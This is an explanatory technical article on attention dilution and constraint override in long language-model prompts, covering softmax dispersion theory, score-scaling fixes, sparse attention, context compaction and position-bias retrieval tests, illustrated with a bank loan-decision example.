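# Attention dilution and constraint override in language models given long prompts with many features

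## What attention dilution and constraint override mean

Attention dilution is a drop in the weight a language model gives to the relevant part of its input when other text is added. Constraint override occurs when a model breaks an instruction that still applies, though it follows the same instruction when the prompt is short or when someone restates it. The two terms often appear together because many engineers believe that dilution causes override and also worsens reasoning. Dilution is a proposed cause of errors, while override is a type of error, and either can occur without the other.

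### Tokens, context and attention

Language models process text in tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. The context is all the text a model has available for one answer: the operator's instructions, the user's question, any documents, descriptions of the software tools it may call, and earlier turns of the conversation. The context window is the maximum size of the context. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, defines the window as also including the response.

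Suppose a bank uses a model to prepare decisions on home loans. For each applicant, the bank's software assembles one prompt containing 40 fields, three documents and 15 rules. The fields come from the application form and the credit file, and include stated income, monthly debt payments, a credit score, months in the present job, two postcodes and a free-text remark from the branch. The documents are a tax return, six months of bank statements and a surveyor's valuation of the house. Some rules cover the decision ("if the form and the tax return disagree about income, use the lower figure"), some cover how the model should work ("send nothing to the applicant until a loan officer confirms"), and some cover the written result ("open with the decision").

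The loan prompt contains 300 words of fields, 12,000 words of documents and 450 words of rules, which come to about 17,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification of a 2026 model, lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which 922,000 can be input. The prompt fills less than 2% of that, so lack of room is not the reason for any failure on it.

The proposed reason is how the model combines its tokens. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. The Transformer's central operation is attention. A component called an attention head scores how well the token it is processing matches each token available to it, then converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Every token also has a list of numbers called its value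 vector, and the head outputs the average of these vectors using those weights.

Suppose the model is about to write the applicant's income. One attention head gives a weight of 0.7 to the income line of the tax return, 0.2 to the income on the form, and spreads the last 0.1 over everything else. Then the bank adds a fourth document. The weights must still sum to 1, so any weight on the new tokens comes from the old ones. If the new document takes 0.2 and the old tokens' scores do not change, the weight on the tax line falls from 0.7 to 0.56, a drop called attention dilution. The model's own writing can also cause dilution. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out that a prompt occupies a fixed number of positions while the text after it keeps growing, so the prompt's share of attention shrinks.

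A smaller weight need not mean a worse answer. Vaswani and colleagues listed "reduced effective resolution" as an effect of averaging, and gave each layer of their model several heads to counteract it. One head can put most of its weight on the tax line while another spreads its weight over the whole file. Weight is also a poor measure of a token's influence. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) expresses a token's contribution to the output as the product of three factors: its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to the output, and how closely the two point in the same direction. A token with a weight of 0.05 can therefore affect the output more than one with a weight of 0.3, if the second token's vector is short or points in a different direction from the output.

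### Four loads that grow together

When people complain that a prompt overloads a model, they may mean any of four kinds of load. In the loan case, we can increase each one separately with some care.

| Load | What grows | How to raise it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Tokens in the prompt | Append the bank's general terms, which have no bearing on the decision |
| Competing content | Text that resembles or contradicts the needed text | Swap those terms for an equally long tax return from three years ago, with a different income |
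| Features to combine | Separate pieces of input that the answer depends on | Keep the same file, but ask whether the applicant can afford the loan instead of asking for the credit score |
| Rules to obey | Constraints in force | Add five rules and cut as many words from the general terms |

The general terms and the old tax return are both distractors, meaning text that the answer does not need. The tax return is a hard distractor because a model can mistake its income figure for the right one. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from a company that makes retrieval software, makes the same distinction but uses "distractor" only for related but wrong text and calls the rest irrelevant content. The 40 fields are heterogeneous features, meaning that they differ in kind. They include a credit score, a date and a branch manager's remark, and no single operation handles them all.

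In practice, the loads usually increase together. If the applicant's partner joins the application, the prompt gains a second tax return, perhaps twenty more fields, an income figure that is easy to confuse with the first, and a rule or two about joint liability. If the model then makes more mistakes, nobody can tell from the mistakes alone which load caused them. Rules also accumulate over time. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes the prompt of InterviewMate, a system that coaches people live during job interviews. The prompt grew past 60 lines as its developers added style guidelines, word limits and a requirement to use exact numbers, each reasonable by itself.

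Researchers who build tests run into the same problem. Chroma gives the example of a test in which the model searches a network of linked nodes. A longer prompt means a larger network, so the task gets harder as the text gets longer. To avoid this, Chroma keeps the question and the sentence that answers it fixed and varies only the surrounding text.

Kutomanov (2026) argues in *Instruction Capacity* that counting rules cleanly is harder. The rules in most tests govern one shared piece of text, so every new rule narrows what the others permit. A loan letter can easily give a reason for every field it relies on. If the letter must also stay under 150 words, the task may be close to impossible, and a failure would reveal little about how many instructions the model can hold. Kutomanov instead uses rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text. Each rule governs only its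 own part of the answer, and a program can check every application. The drawback is that this task is unlike real work, such as writing loan letters.

### How a rule comes to be broken

A constraint is an instruction that limits how a task may be done and stays in force until someone withdraws it. An example is "Send nothing to the applicant until a loan officer confirms." Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, use the term "side constraint" for nearly the same thing. Their definition includes a test, which is whether removing the instruction would change the acceptable ways to reach the task's goal but leave the goal intact.

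A broken constraint counts as an override only if the same model follows that constraint under easier conditions. If a model cannot keep to a word limit in a one-page prompt, it will also fail in a fifty-page prompt, and the extra pages are not the cause. A model that does follow the constraint under easier conditions can come to break it in three ways.

The rule may have too little influence on the model's output. The prompt still contains the rule word for word, and no other instruction contradicts it, yet the model uses the higher income from the form when the rule requires the lower one. Dilution would directly explain only this kind of failure.

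The rule may also no longer be in the context. When a long session nears the limit of the window, many systems use compaction, which replaces the older part of the session with a summary. Anthropic's engineering guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* recommends the technique but warns that an overly aggressive summary can drop details whose importance only becomes apparent later. A single loan case would not trigger compaction, but an agent (a model that works through many steps and calls tools) might well trigger it by handling one applicant after another in the same session. Wang and colleagues set their test agent to compact once its context passed 100,000 tokens, a point the bank's agent would reach with its sixth applicant.

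Rules are more vulnerable to being lost in compaction than most content. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains that an agent can reopen its files after compaction, but a rule from the conversation exists only in the context. If the loan officer typed "send nothing until I confirm" in the morning and the summary at noon omits it, the agent no longer has that rule in the afternoon. Dilution could at most explain why the model that wrote the summary left the rule out.

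Finally, the model may break a rule because it follows a conflicting instruction. Suppose one of the bank's rules requires the model to work through the applicant's finances before it decides, while another requires it to open with the decision. A model writes from left to right, so it cannot obey both unless it reasons in hidden tokens before it answers. Jo describes such a conflict in InterviewMate. The prompt specified a fixed sequence of reasoning (situation, task, action, result) but also contained the directive "Lead with specifics", which led the model to state its conclusion before its reasoning. Jo calls this "instruction dilution", but the two instructions would presumably still conflict in a three-line prompt.

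These failures can look identical to an observer because the applicant receives a letter that nobody approved in either case. But they need different fixes. Shortening the prompt doesn't resolve a contradiction, and a rule that the summary drops can't be fixed by rewording it. Good experiments therefore try to tell the failures apart. Wang and colleagues ran sessions from the same summary and the same mailbox, but restated the constraint in the user's next message in only some of them. Violations that disappear when the constraint is restated are plausibly due to deletion, and any that remain need another explanation.

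### The claim under test

Put together, the usual argument has four links:

1. Adding input lowers the attention weight on the tokens that matter.
2. Lower weight on the needed facts makes the model's reasoning worse.
3. Lower weight on the rules lets constraints lapse.
4. Therefore one model call, or one continuous session, is unreliable for work such as the loan case.

Anthropic writes that models have an "attention budget" and that "every new token introduced depletes this budget by some amount". In *StateGate*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to rules. They argue that a long context dilutes key instructions and the agent skips steps, so a program outside the model should enforce the rules. Their introduction takes the dilution as given.

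Researchers can test whether added text lowers the weight on relevant tokens by keeping the relevant text fixed, adding other text and comparing the attention weights before and after. If trained heads scored the relevant tokens so far above the others that they lost almost no weight to the added text, that would be evidence against the claim.

Showing that lower attention weights cause reasoning errors is harder, because long prompts could reduce both the weights and the accuracy independently. Anthropic itself mentions another possible cause, which is that training data contain more short sequences than long ones, so models have had less practice with connections across a long context. The strongest evidence for dilution would be an intervention that restored the right answers by raising the weight on the needed tokens without changing the prompt. If the errors persisted even when experimenters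 blocked all attention to the added text, dilution could hardly be their main cause.

Dilution is supported as the cause of broken constraints when a model follows a rule in a short prompt but breaks it increasingly often as neutral text is added, with the rule still present and nothing contradicting it. Recovery after the rule is restated also fits, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because restating a rule also moves it to the end of the prompt and adds emphasis. Lapses that appear only after compaction, or that stop when a conflicting instruction is deleted, would count against dilution as the cause.

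Even if the first three links held, the conclusion about single calls would not follow, because dividing the task can also do harm. The bank could keep each prompt short by having one call read the valuation, another read the tax return, and a third decide from their reports. But each handoff between calls can lose information. The first call might report the value of the house and leave out the surveyor's assumption that the owner will repair the roof. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, argue that dividing the task helps once the harm it avoids from diluted attention exceeds the harm from handoffs. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) starts from the opposite presumption. A single call has all the information and messages derived from it cannot contain more, so division can help only once the model's use of its context has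 degraded far enough. Both papers make the answer depend on the size of that degradation. A fair test would give both arrangements the same model, information and token budget. A consistent win for the divided pipeline would support the conclusion, and a tie or a loss would count against it.

Different kinds of evidence are useful for different things. Mathematical proofs can show what must happen to the attention weights under stated assumptions about the scores, but not whether trained models meet those assumptions. Controlled experiments can increase one load while holding the others constant, which makes them the best guide to causes, though their tasks are often far simpler than a loan decision. Simulated agent sessions are closer to real work and can record when an agent breaks a rule, but several loads usually grow at once. Incidents with deployed agents prove that a failure can happen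 and do harm outside the laboratory, but not how often it happens. They seldom reveal its cause, because nobody ran the same session with a shorter prompt. Comparisons of single calls with divided pipelines are the most relevant to what the bank should build, but a poorly designed pipeline can perform worse for reasons unrelated to attention.

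## What the mathematics of attention predicts

The relevant token loses less attention weight to dilution when its score exceeds the other tokens' scores by a wider gap. A model learns this gap in training, and most of the theory concerns how large it has to be.

### The margin a token needs

An attention head scores a token by multiplying two vectors: a query, which comes from the token the head is processing, and a key, which comes from the token it is scoring. Softmax then turns the scores into weights:

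wᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / [e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T) + … + e^(sₙ/T)]

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, wᵢ is its weight, n is the number of tokens and T is the temperature. Lowering T has the same effect as multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1, which widens the gaps between them and moves weight towards the highest-scoring tokens. An ordinary Transformer uses the same T for prompts of any length, so we can set it to 1.

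Suppose the relevant token in a prompt of n tokens outscores each of the others by the same logit margin, D. Its attention weight is then e^D / (e^D + n − 1). A margin of 5 gives the token about 148 times the weight of each other token, so it receives about 60% of the attention in a prompt of 100 tokens but only about 0.15% in a prompt of 100,000.

| Tokens in context | Weight at a margin of 5 | Weight at a margin of 10 | Margin that holds a weight of 0.5 |
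|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.996 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 6.9 |
| 17,000 (the loan prompt) | 0.0087 | 0.56 | 9.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.18 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 0.022 | 13.8 |

For a token to hold half the attention weight, e^D must equal n − 1, so the margin D must grow as the logarithm of the number of tokens n. Each tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 to the required margin. This growth is fairly slow, and a head needs only twice the margin at a million tokens that it needs at 1,000.

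Competing tokens in real prompts don't all have the same score. Suppose that in the loan prompt the applicant's current income scores 12 higher than each of 16,998 ordinary tokens, but only 1 higher than the income figure on an old tax return. The current income then gets a weight of 0.68, the old figure gets 0.25, and the ordinary tokens together get 0.07. This one hard distractor gets more than three times as much weight as all the ordinary tokens combined. If real margins are close to these, text that resembles the relevant fact should do far more harm per token than neutral text.

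### Why the weights must eventually disperse

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. If all n scores lie within a fixed range of width δ, called the spread, then at a temperature of 1 every weight lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n. As n grows, all the weights shrink in proportion to 1/n, including the weight on the relevant token. The paper calls this dispersion.

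The proof requires the scores to be bounded, so it would not apply to a margin that kept growing with log n. A second theorem shows that a Transformer with fixed parameters can't produce such a margin. Its vocabulary is finite, so its inputs come from a finite set of vectors. Each layer is a continuous function, and attention only averages vectors, so everything the layers compute stays within a bounded region, however long the prompt. The queries and keys are therefore bounded, and so are their products, the scores.

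The theorem guarantees dispersion at some prompt length, but that length may exceed any prompt people will write. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, and measured the spread in every head, which averaged 5.7 and 5.8 respectively. A spread of 5.8 caps any single weight at about 0.08 for a prompt of 4,000 tokens and at 0.0003 for a million. But the widest spread in Gemma 7B was 32.7, and for that head the cap has no effect until the prompt passes 100 trillion tokens. The average head must therefore become diffuse in a long prompt, but the theorem puts no practical limit on the head with the widest spread. Even a wide spread doesn't prove a wide margin, because spread is measured from the lowest score in the file, and the scores closest to the relevant token's may be far above that.

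The same paper connects dispersion to errors. Suppose a classifier with one attention head must report the highest item in a set that has one high item and many copies of a low one. Once the weight on the high item falls below the smallest difference the computer can represent, the output is the same with or without that item, so the classifier must get one of the two cases wrong. With a spread of 5.8 and a precision of one part in ten million, this happens at around three billion items. The network that Veličković and colleagues trained failed at much smaller sizes, too early for rounding to explain. It learned to name the class of the largest item on sets of up to 16 items, where it was right 98.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 53.8% at 1,024 items and 12.4% at 16,384, close to the 10% that guessing would give.

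### Scaling the scores with length

If the margin has to grow as log n, the obvious fix is to multiply every score by c log n, where c is a constant. A token with a margin of D before scaling then gets a weight of roughly 1 / (1 + n^(1 − cD)). As the prompt grows, this weight approaches 1 when cD is above 1 but still falls to zero when cD is below 1, so the scaling mainly helps tokens that already had a large enough lead.

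Too large a multiplier causes the opposite failure. In *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) study a simplified model in which every token has a score of 1 with itself and a lower score, ρ, with every other token. They multiply the scores by γ log n and find a threshold at γ = 1/(1 − ρ). Below the threshold, each token averages almost evenly over the whole context, while above it each token attends only to itself and the layer carries no information between tokens. They present their analysis as a justification for methods already in use. The Qwen models and a technique called scalable softmax multiply by log n, and YaRN, a method for extending context windows, multiplies by (log n)².

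Those two multipliers differ considerably at long lengths, and other theories predict different ones. If the scores behave like random draws from a bell curve, the right multiplier grows only as the square root of log n. The gap between the highest of n draws and the average widens as n grows, so the multiplier doesn't need to grow as much. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead models the keys as random points on a sphere in d dimensions. As the number of tokens grows, the keys nearest the query face closer rivals, so the gaps between their scores shrink and the multiplier must grow as a power of n, n^(2/(d−1)). Going from 1,000 tokens to a million would require a 32-fold increase if d is 5, but only about 11% if d is 128.

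Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, reconcile these laws by counting the tokens whose scores are close to the highest. For one row of attention scores, let N(t) be the number of tokens whose score is within t of the highest, including the highest itself, and let Λ be the largest value of (log N(t)) / t over all t above zero. They prove that Λ gives the right order of magnitude for the multiplier. If the multiplier grows more slowly than Λ, the top two weights become indistinguishable, and if it grows faster, all the weight ends up on one token.

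In the example with equal competitors, N(t) jumps from 1 to n at t = D, so Λ is log n / D. For 1,000 tokens and a margin of 5, Λ is 1.4, which raises the margin to the 6.9 in the table. If the loan file contains 19 figures within 1 point of the correct income, and the other 17,000 tokens trail by 12, the 19 close figures require a multiplier of log 20 / 1, or 3.0, while the other tokens require only 0.8. The sharpness that attention needs then depends on the few similar figures and hardly at all on the file's length.

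The laws conflict because they make different assumptions about the competing tokens. Bruno and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their own result. Tests on real models partly support this explanation. Hayase and Karakida ran Qwen-7B-Chat beyond its training length of 8,192 tokens and tried multipliers of the form (log n)^ξ. The model predicted text best with ξ at about 2.5 for 16,384 tokens and 2.0 for 32,768, and the gap counts from its attention scores gave 2.3 and 1.75. A much smaller model, which learned its own multipliers in training, ended up with exponents between 0.35 and 0.46, where the gap counts gave 0.52 to 0.69. The counts correctly showed whether each model's exponent was above or below 1, but they have to be computed from the model's own scores. Nobody can yet derive Λ from a model's design or training data, so the framework is useful for diagnosing an existing model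 but not for predicting how a new one will behave.

### Giving irrelevant tokens no weight at all

Softmax gives every token some weight, however small, and a million small weights add up. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro et al., 2025) instead uses α-entmax, a family of functions that can output exact zeros, where α controls how readily weights drop to zero. When α is 2, the function subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights sum to 1. If two tokens score 2.0 and 1.8 and a thousand others score 0, the threshold is 1.4, so the first two tokens get weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the rest get zero. Softmax would give the top token less than 0.01 for the same scores. Adding another million tokens with scores of 0 would leave the α-entmax weights of the first two tokens unchanged.

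The threshold is hard to set for lengths the model hasn't seen, so Vasylenko and colleagues add a length-dependent multiplier that each head learns for itself. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens to look up stored values by their keys, and tested them on sequences up to 1,024 times longer. At the longest length, entmax with this multiplier scored 95.3%, softmax with a log n multiplier 26.7%, plain entmax 9.3% and ordinary softmax 3.0%. Ordinary softmax still scored 97.8% at 64 times the training length, so dispersion did little visible harm on this task until sequences were far longer than those in training. On a number-sorting task, every method scored zero at eight times the training length.

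Another option is to keep only the k highest scores and apply softmax to those. *DashAttention* (2026) proves in two lines that this prevents dispersion, since the weight can never spread over more than k tokens. But it helps only if the needed tokens are among those kept. In the lookup test of Vasylenko and colleagues, a model that kept the top 32 scores fell to 6.2% at only four times its training length, far below ordinary softmax.

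These methods also did well in a more ordinary setting. Vasylenko and colleagues trained language models with 420 million parameters on 2,048-token texts, then asked them to find one fact planted in 16,000 tokens of text. The adaptive version succeeded 97.4% of the time, the log n multiplier 75.2% and softmax 0.8%. On a harder variant at 8,000 tokens, the best method succeeded 25.4% of the time. The modified models were trained with the changed function from the start, so a user can't simply switch it on in an existing model.

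### Retrieval from a million tokens

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of repair at a scale where dilution should be severe. They trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to output the four-digit code of the document that answers a question, given the question and a collection of documents. The collections held 256 documents in training and up to 10,000 (about a million tokens) in testing. On MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, the model output the right code 95.8% of the time with 500 documents and 0.2% of the time with 10,000.

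The researchers then examined layer 19 of the network, where the model selects the first digit of its answer. With 500 documents, the part of the layer's output that came from the right document was 0.91 times as long as the whole output vector. With 10,000 it was 0.01 times as long. The whole vector shrank by only about a third, so the layer's output was still strong but came almost entirely from the wrong documents. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still scored the right document highest for 33% of questions, while the model named it for 18.8%. With 10,000 documents, a head scored it highest for only 8% of questions, so by then the scores, as well as the weights, were failing to pick out the right document.

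Gollapudi and colleagues compared several changes and a dense retriever, which is a conventional search model that encodes each document separately and compares it with the question. The table gives the percentage of questions answered with the right document from a collection of 10,000. HotpotQA is a second set of questions.

| Method | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch, unchanged | 0.2 | 0.5 |
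| Additive sink: an extra term that absorbs weight when no token scores highly | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Scores multiplied by log of the number of documents | about 17 | 57 |
| Pruning: later layers attend only to the 256 best-scoring documents | 18.8 | 78.5 |
| Multiplier and pruning together | about 20 | about 73 |
| Dense retriever | 20.2 | 79.5 |

The pruned model recovered many of the right answers with the prompt unchanged, which is close to the strongest evidence for dilution. The sink's weak result also fits dilution, because an extra term in the denominator lowers all the weights proportionally and can't raise the right document's weight relative to the others. One confound is that the pruned model attends to 256 documents, exactly the number it had in training, so some of the recovery may come from returning its later layers to that number.

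The dense retriever has no softmax across documents and so can't suffer from dilution between them, yet its score on MS MARCO also fell, from 95.5% to 20.2%. Most of the drop on that test therefore comes from having to choose among more near matches, and dilution can account for roughly the last 20 points. On HotpotQA the dense retriever still scored 79.5%, so dilution plausibly explains most of the collapse there. The dense retriever's drop on MS MARCO also weakens the evidence from Google's Gemini-3-flash, which had no training for the task and fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test. Gollapudi and colleagues take that fall as a sign that the problem is general, but the dense retriever fell about as far without any dilution.

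The multiplier raised the right document's share of attention in layer 19 from 0.0018 to 0.019. That was still only about 2%, but with it the model came within a few points of the dense retriever on MS MARCO.

### What stays wrong at zero temperature

As the temperature approaches zero, softmax puts all its weight on the highest score and dispersion disappears. Any errors that remain must have another cause, so zero temperature is a useful diagnostic. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) applies this diagnostic to already trained networks.

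In some cases, dispersion caused nearly all the errors. Mohsenvand trained attention layers on the card game SET, in which the layer must judge whether any two cards on the table complete a set with a card in hand. The training tables had 8 cards, which make 28 pairs. With 364 cards there are 66,066 pairs, and accuracy fell to 72.0%. The same parameters at zero temperature were right 99.8% of the time, so the layers had learned the rule, but averaging had obscured the answer.

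Sharper attention did not solve the task of finding the largest item, on which Veličković and colleagues had seen softmax fail. Mohsenvand trained networks of the same design, and at zero temperature they were right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items. The learned scores contained small errors that depended on an item's class, between 2 and 6 thousandths of the full range. Such errors seldom matter in a set of 16 items, but in a set of 4,096, items adjacent in value are only about a quarter of a thousandth apart. The wrong item therefore often gets the highest score, and sharpening attention gives it even more weight. Mohsenvand calls this a failure of resolution. In the loan case, it would correspond to a head that scores last year's income slightly above this year's.

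A third failure affects networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and carry numerical values from one pass to the next. On a search task, the correct answer's lead was about 15 at the depths covered in training. At greater depths it shrank to between −0.6 and 4.4, and the network gave the wrong answer wherever the lead was negative. Some tasks also need more sequential steps as they grow, and changing how the scores are read doesn't remove that need. All of these failures get worse with larger inputs, so anyone looking only at the outputs could easily mistake them for dilution.

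### Position bias before training

In the standard design, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, a restriction called causal masking. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that causal masking favours the start of the prompt, and more so in deeper networks. Its theory, which covers attention alone, predicts that with enough layers the first token ends up with all the influence. Real models don't behave this way, and more often show a U-shape, in which the beginning and end of the prompt have more influence than the middle.

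*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives a U-shaped pattern of influence by token position in untrained networks. Before training, attention scores are close to zero, so each token averages almost evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. With three tokens and two layers, the third token gives each token a weight of 1/3, but in the second layer it averages over first-layer outputs that all include the first token. The first token therefore has a total influence of 0.61 on the third token's final output, compared with 0.28 for the second token and 0.11 for the third. Transformers also have residual connections, which add each token's previous vector to the layer's output. If half of each layer's output comes through the residual connection, the influences become 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, which already form a small U.

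Let x be a token's position in a long prompt, scaled from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. For a model with H layers and causal masking alone, Chowdhury's primacy term is (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!, which rises without limit as x approaches 0. Adding residual connections blends this term with the corresponding terms for fewer layers. It also adds the recency term, a spike of size (1 − α)^H at the last token, where α is the share of each layer's output that comes from attention. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with 2,048 tokens, the ranking of positions by measured influence almost perfectly matched the prediction (a correlation of 0.99). Removing the position encoding, the component that represents token order, made almost no difference.

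Chowdhury concludes that "lost in the middle" is "a structural inevitability of deep autoregressive transformers". The paper's opening pages include a more careful statement, "We do not claim that this bias is insurmountable". The exact result is much narrower than the conclusion because it assumes even attention, and training is meant to make attention uneven. The evidence about trained models comes from one small model, Qwen2-0.5B, at 2,048 tokens. Its U-shape survived training, and the ratio between the peak and the trough grew from about 100 to about 1,000. These ratios measure how strongly a small change in an input token affects the output, and a token with little influence of this kind can still be easy to retrieve when a question calls for it.

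Before training, the recency term applies only to the last token, so it would not increase the influence of a rule in the last paragraph of the loan prompt. In the trained model, high influence extended over the last 10–15% of the text, a spread that Chowdhury attributes to learning.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim of inevitability more directly. It lets the share of attention vary from layer to layer and proves that influence collapses onto the first token if the sum of these shares over all layers is infinite, but not if it is finite. Chowdhury's α is the same in every layer, so his model would also collapse at infinite depth, and its U-shape exists only because real networks have a limited number of layers. At finite depth, the paper finds that causal masking pulls influence towards the start, while residual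 connections and most position encodings pull it towards the end. It notes that the result need not be a U. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the average discrepancy between predicted and measured influence was 0.09 for this theory and 0.62 for the attention-only theory. The predictions use quantities measured in trained models, so they describe how position bias arises in those models but don't show that every model must have it.

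If only structural influence mattered, a rule at the very top of a prompt would be among its best-protected text. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models fail to follow early rules because of dilution. Retrieval tests are needed to show whether accuracy follows these influence curves.

### From attention weights to answers

The theorems describe one attention head at a time, or an average over heads. But Qwen-7B-Chat has 32 layers with 32 heads in each, and a single head with a wide margin may be enough to carry a fact forward. Veličković and colleagues point out that residual connections preserve each token's own information, so later layers can widen the gaps between scores again after a diffuse layer. A model that writes out its reasoning can also copy the applicant's income into its own text and find it there later without searching the tax return.

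*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a second kind of dilution, which a model's depth can cause. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and as the total grows, an early layer's contribution becomes a smaller fraction of the late layers' input. This happens at any prompt length, but it matters more for long prompts because evidence from far back usually enters in the early layers.

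Training can produce larger margins, but Veličković and colleagues prove that the size of the parameters that produce the queries and keys limits the spread of scores. They also warn that very large parameters encourage overfitting. The head then becomes more confident but also more likely to give its highest score to the wrong token.

A wide margin doesn't help when the answer depends on many tokens at once. If a head must attend equally to all 40 fields of the loan application, each field can get at most 1/40 of the head's attention weight, even if the prompt contains nothing else. Different heads could divide up the fields, but the proofs about single relevant tokens don't cover how well models do this.

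Finally, a token with a low weight can still leave a clear signal, because unrelated vectors partly cancel in a head's average. If the competitors' vectors point in random directions and are as long as the relevant one, their combined contribution grows only as the square root of n. The relevant token then matches the noise at a margin of about half of log n, which is 6.9 for a million tokens instead of 13.8. BlockSearch shows how this cancellation can fail. As its collections grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the wrong documents' contribution to the layer 19 output grew in length from 17 to 30, when random directions should have made it shrink. The test documents were mostly chosen because they resembled the right answers, and such text probably pushes the output in a common direction.

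## Retrieval tests: does position in the prompt still matter?

The strongest models of 2026 can find a piece of text almost anywhere in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens. Position still affects smaller models, and it affects some large ones when the question is in the middle of similar questions. Theories of position bias predict that text has more influence at some positions than at others. This matters to a user only if it changes the answer, which retrieval tests can measure directly.

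### The original test

Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The other passages were hard distractors because a search system had picked them as close matches to the question. The researchers then changed only the position of the passage with the answer, so any change in accuracy was due to position.

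With 20 passages, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. The model got 56.1% right with no passages, slightly more than when the right passage was in the middle. Even in 2023, position affected some models less than others. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 was less accurate than GPT-3.5-Turbo when the right passage came first, but its accuracy varied by only about four points across positions.

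In tests like this one, the question usually shares words with the text that answers it, so a model can succeed largely by matching words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) removes that shortcut. In one example, the hidden sentence is that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model must name the character who has been to Dresden. The question and the sentence have no keywords in common, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% in short prompts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models fell below half of their short-prompt scores.

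A smaller logit margin is a likely explanation, since a link through general knowledge probably raises the right sentence's score less than shared words do. Causal masking also makes the link harder to form. When the question comes last, the model processes the sentence about the opera house without access to the question, so it must encode the connection to Dresden in advance. In the loan case, a question about the applicant's children is easier to match with a field labelled "children" than with a bank statement that shows monthly payments to a nursery.

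### The same test on newer models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the multi-document test on eight models, ranging from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each prompt held 20 documents followed by a question, with the answer in document 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20. The researchers used 500 questions in each of four languages and asked every question once per position. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for six of the models with extended reasoning off.

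| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

For comparison, GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap in 2023 was 22 points. The large models' gaps in English are so small that chance may account for much of them. Two points is about ten questions out of 500, and even a model with no position bias will nearly always score higher at the best of five positions than at the worst. Still, most of the models did worse in the middle than at either end, and chance alone would be unlikely to produce that pattern in so many models, so the U-shaped effect of position probably persists, though it is now small.

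Part of the drop from 22 points to 2 probably comes from an easier test rather than better models. Liu and colleagues chose distractors that resembled the question, while Li and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same dataset, and a random passage about another subject is easy to rule out.

The curve became flatter still when DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 reasoned at length before answering. To find out why, the researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of them and missed the most relevant document in 28%. The other 34% had no clear explanation. These results are consistent with the idea that a model can copy the information it needs into its reasoning, after which the information's original position matters less.

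Position effects can also occur in short prompts. Li and colleagues also gave the models exam questions with four options and moved the right answer from A to D. When told to think step by step, GPT-5.2 varied by 3.6 points in English but by 20.8 points in Chinese, although its gap in the Chinese document test was only 2.7 points. Dilution can hardly explain a bias among four short options, so a position effect in a long prompt is evidence of dilution only if something else rules out this kind of bias.

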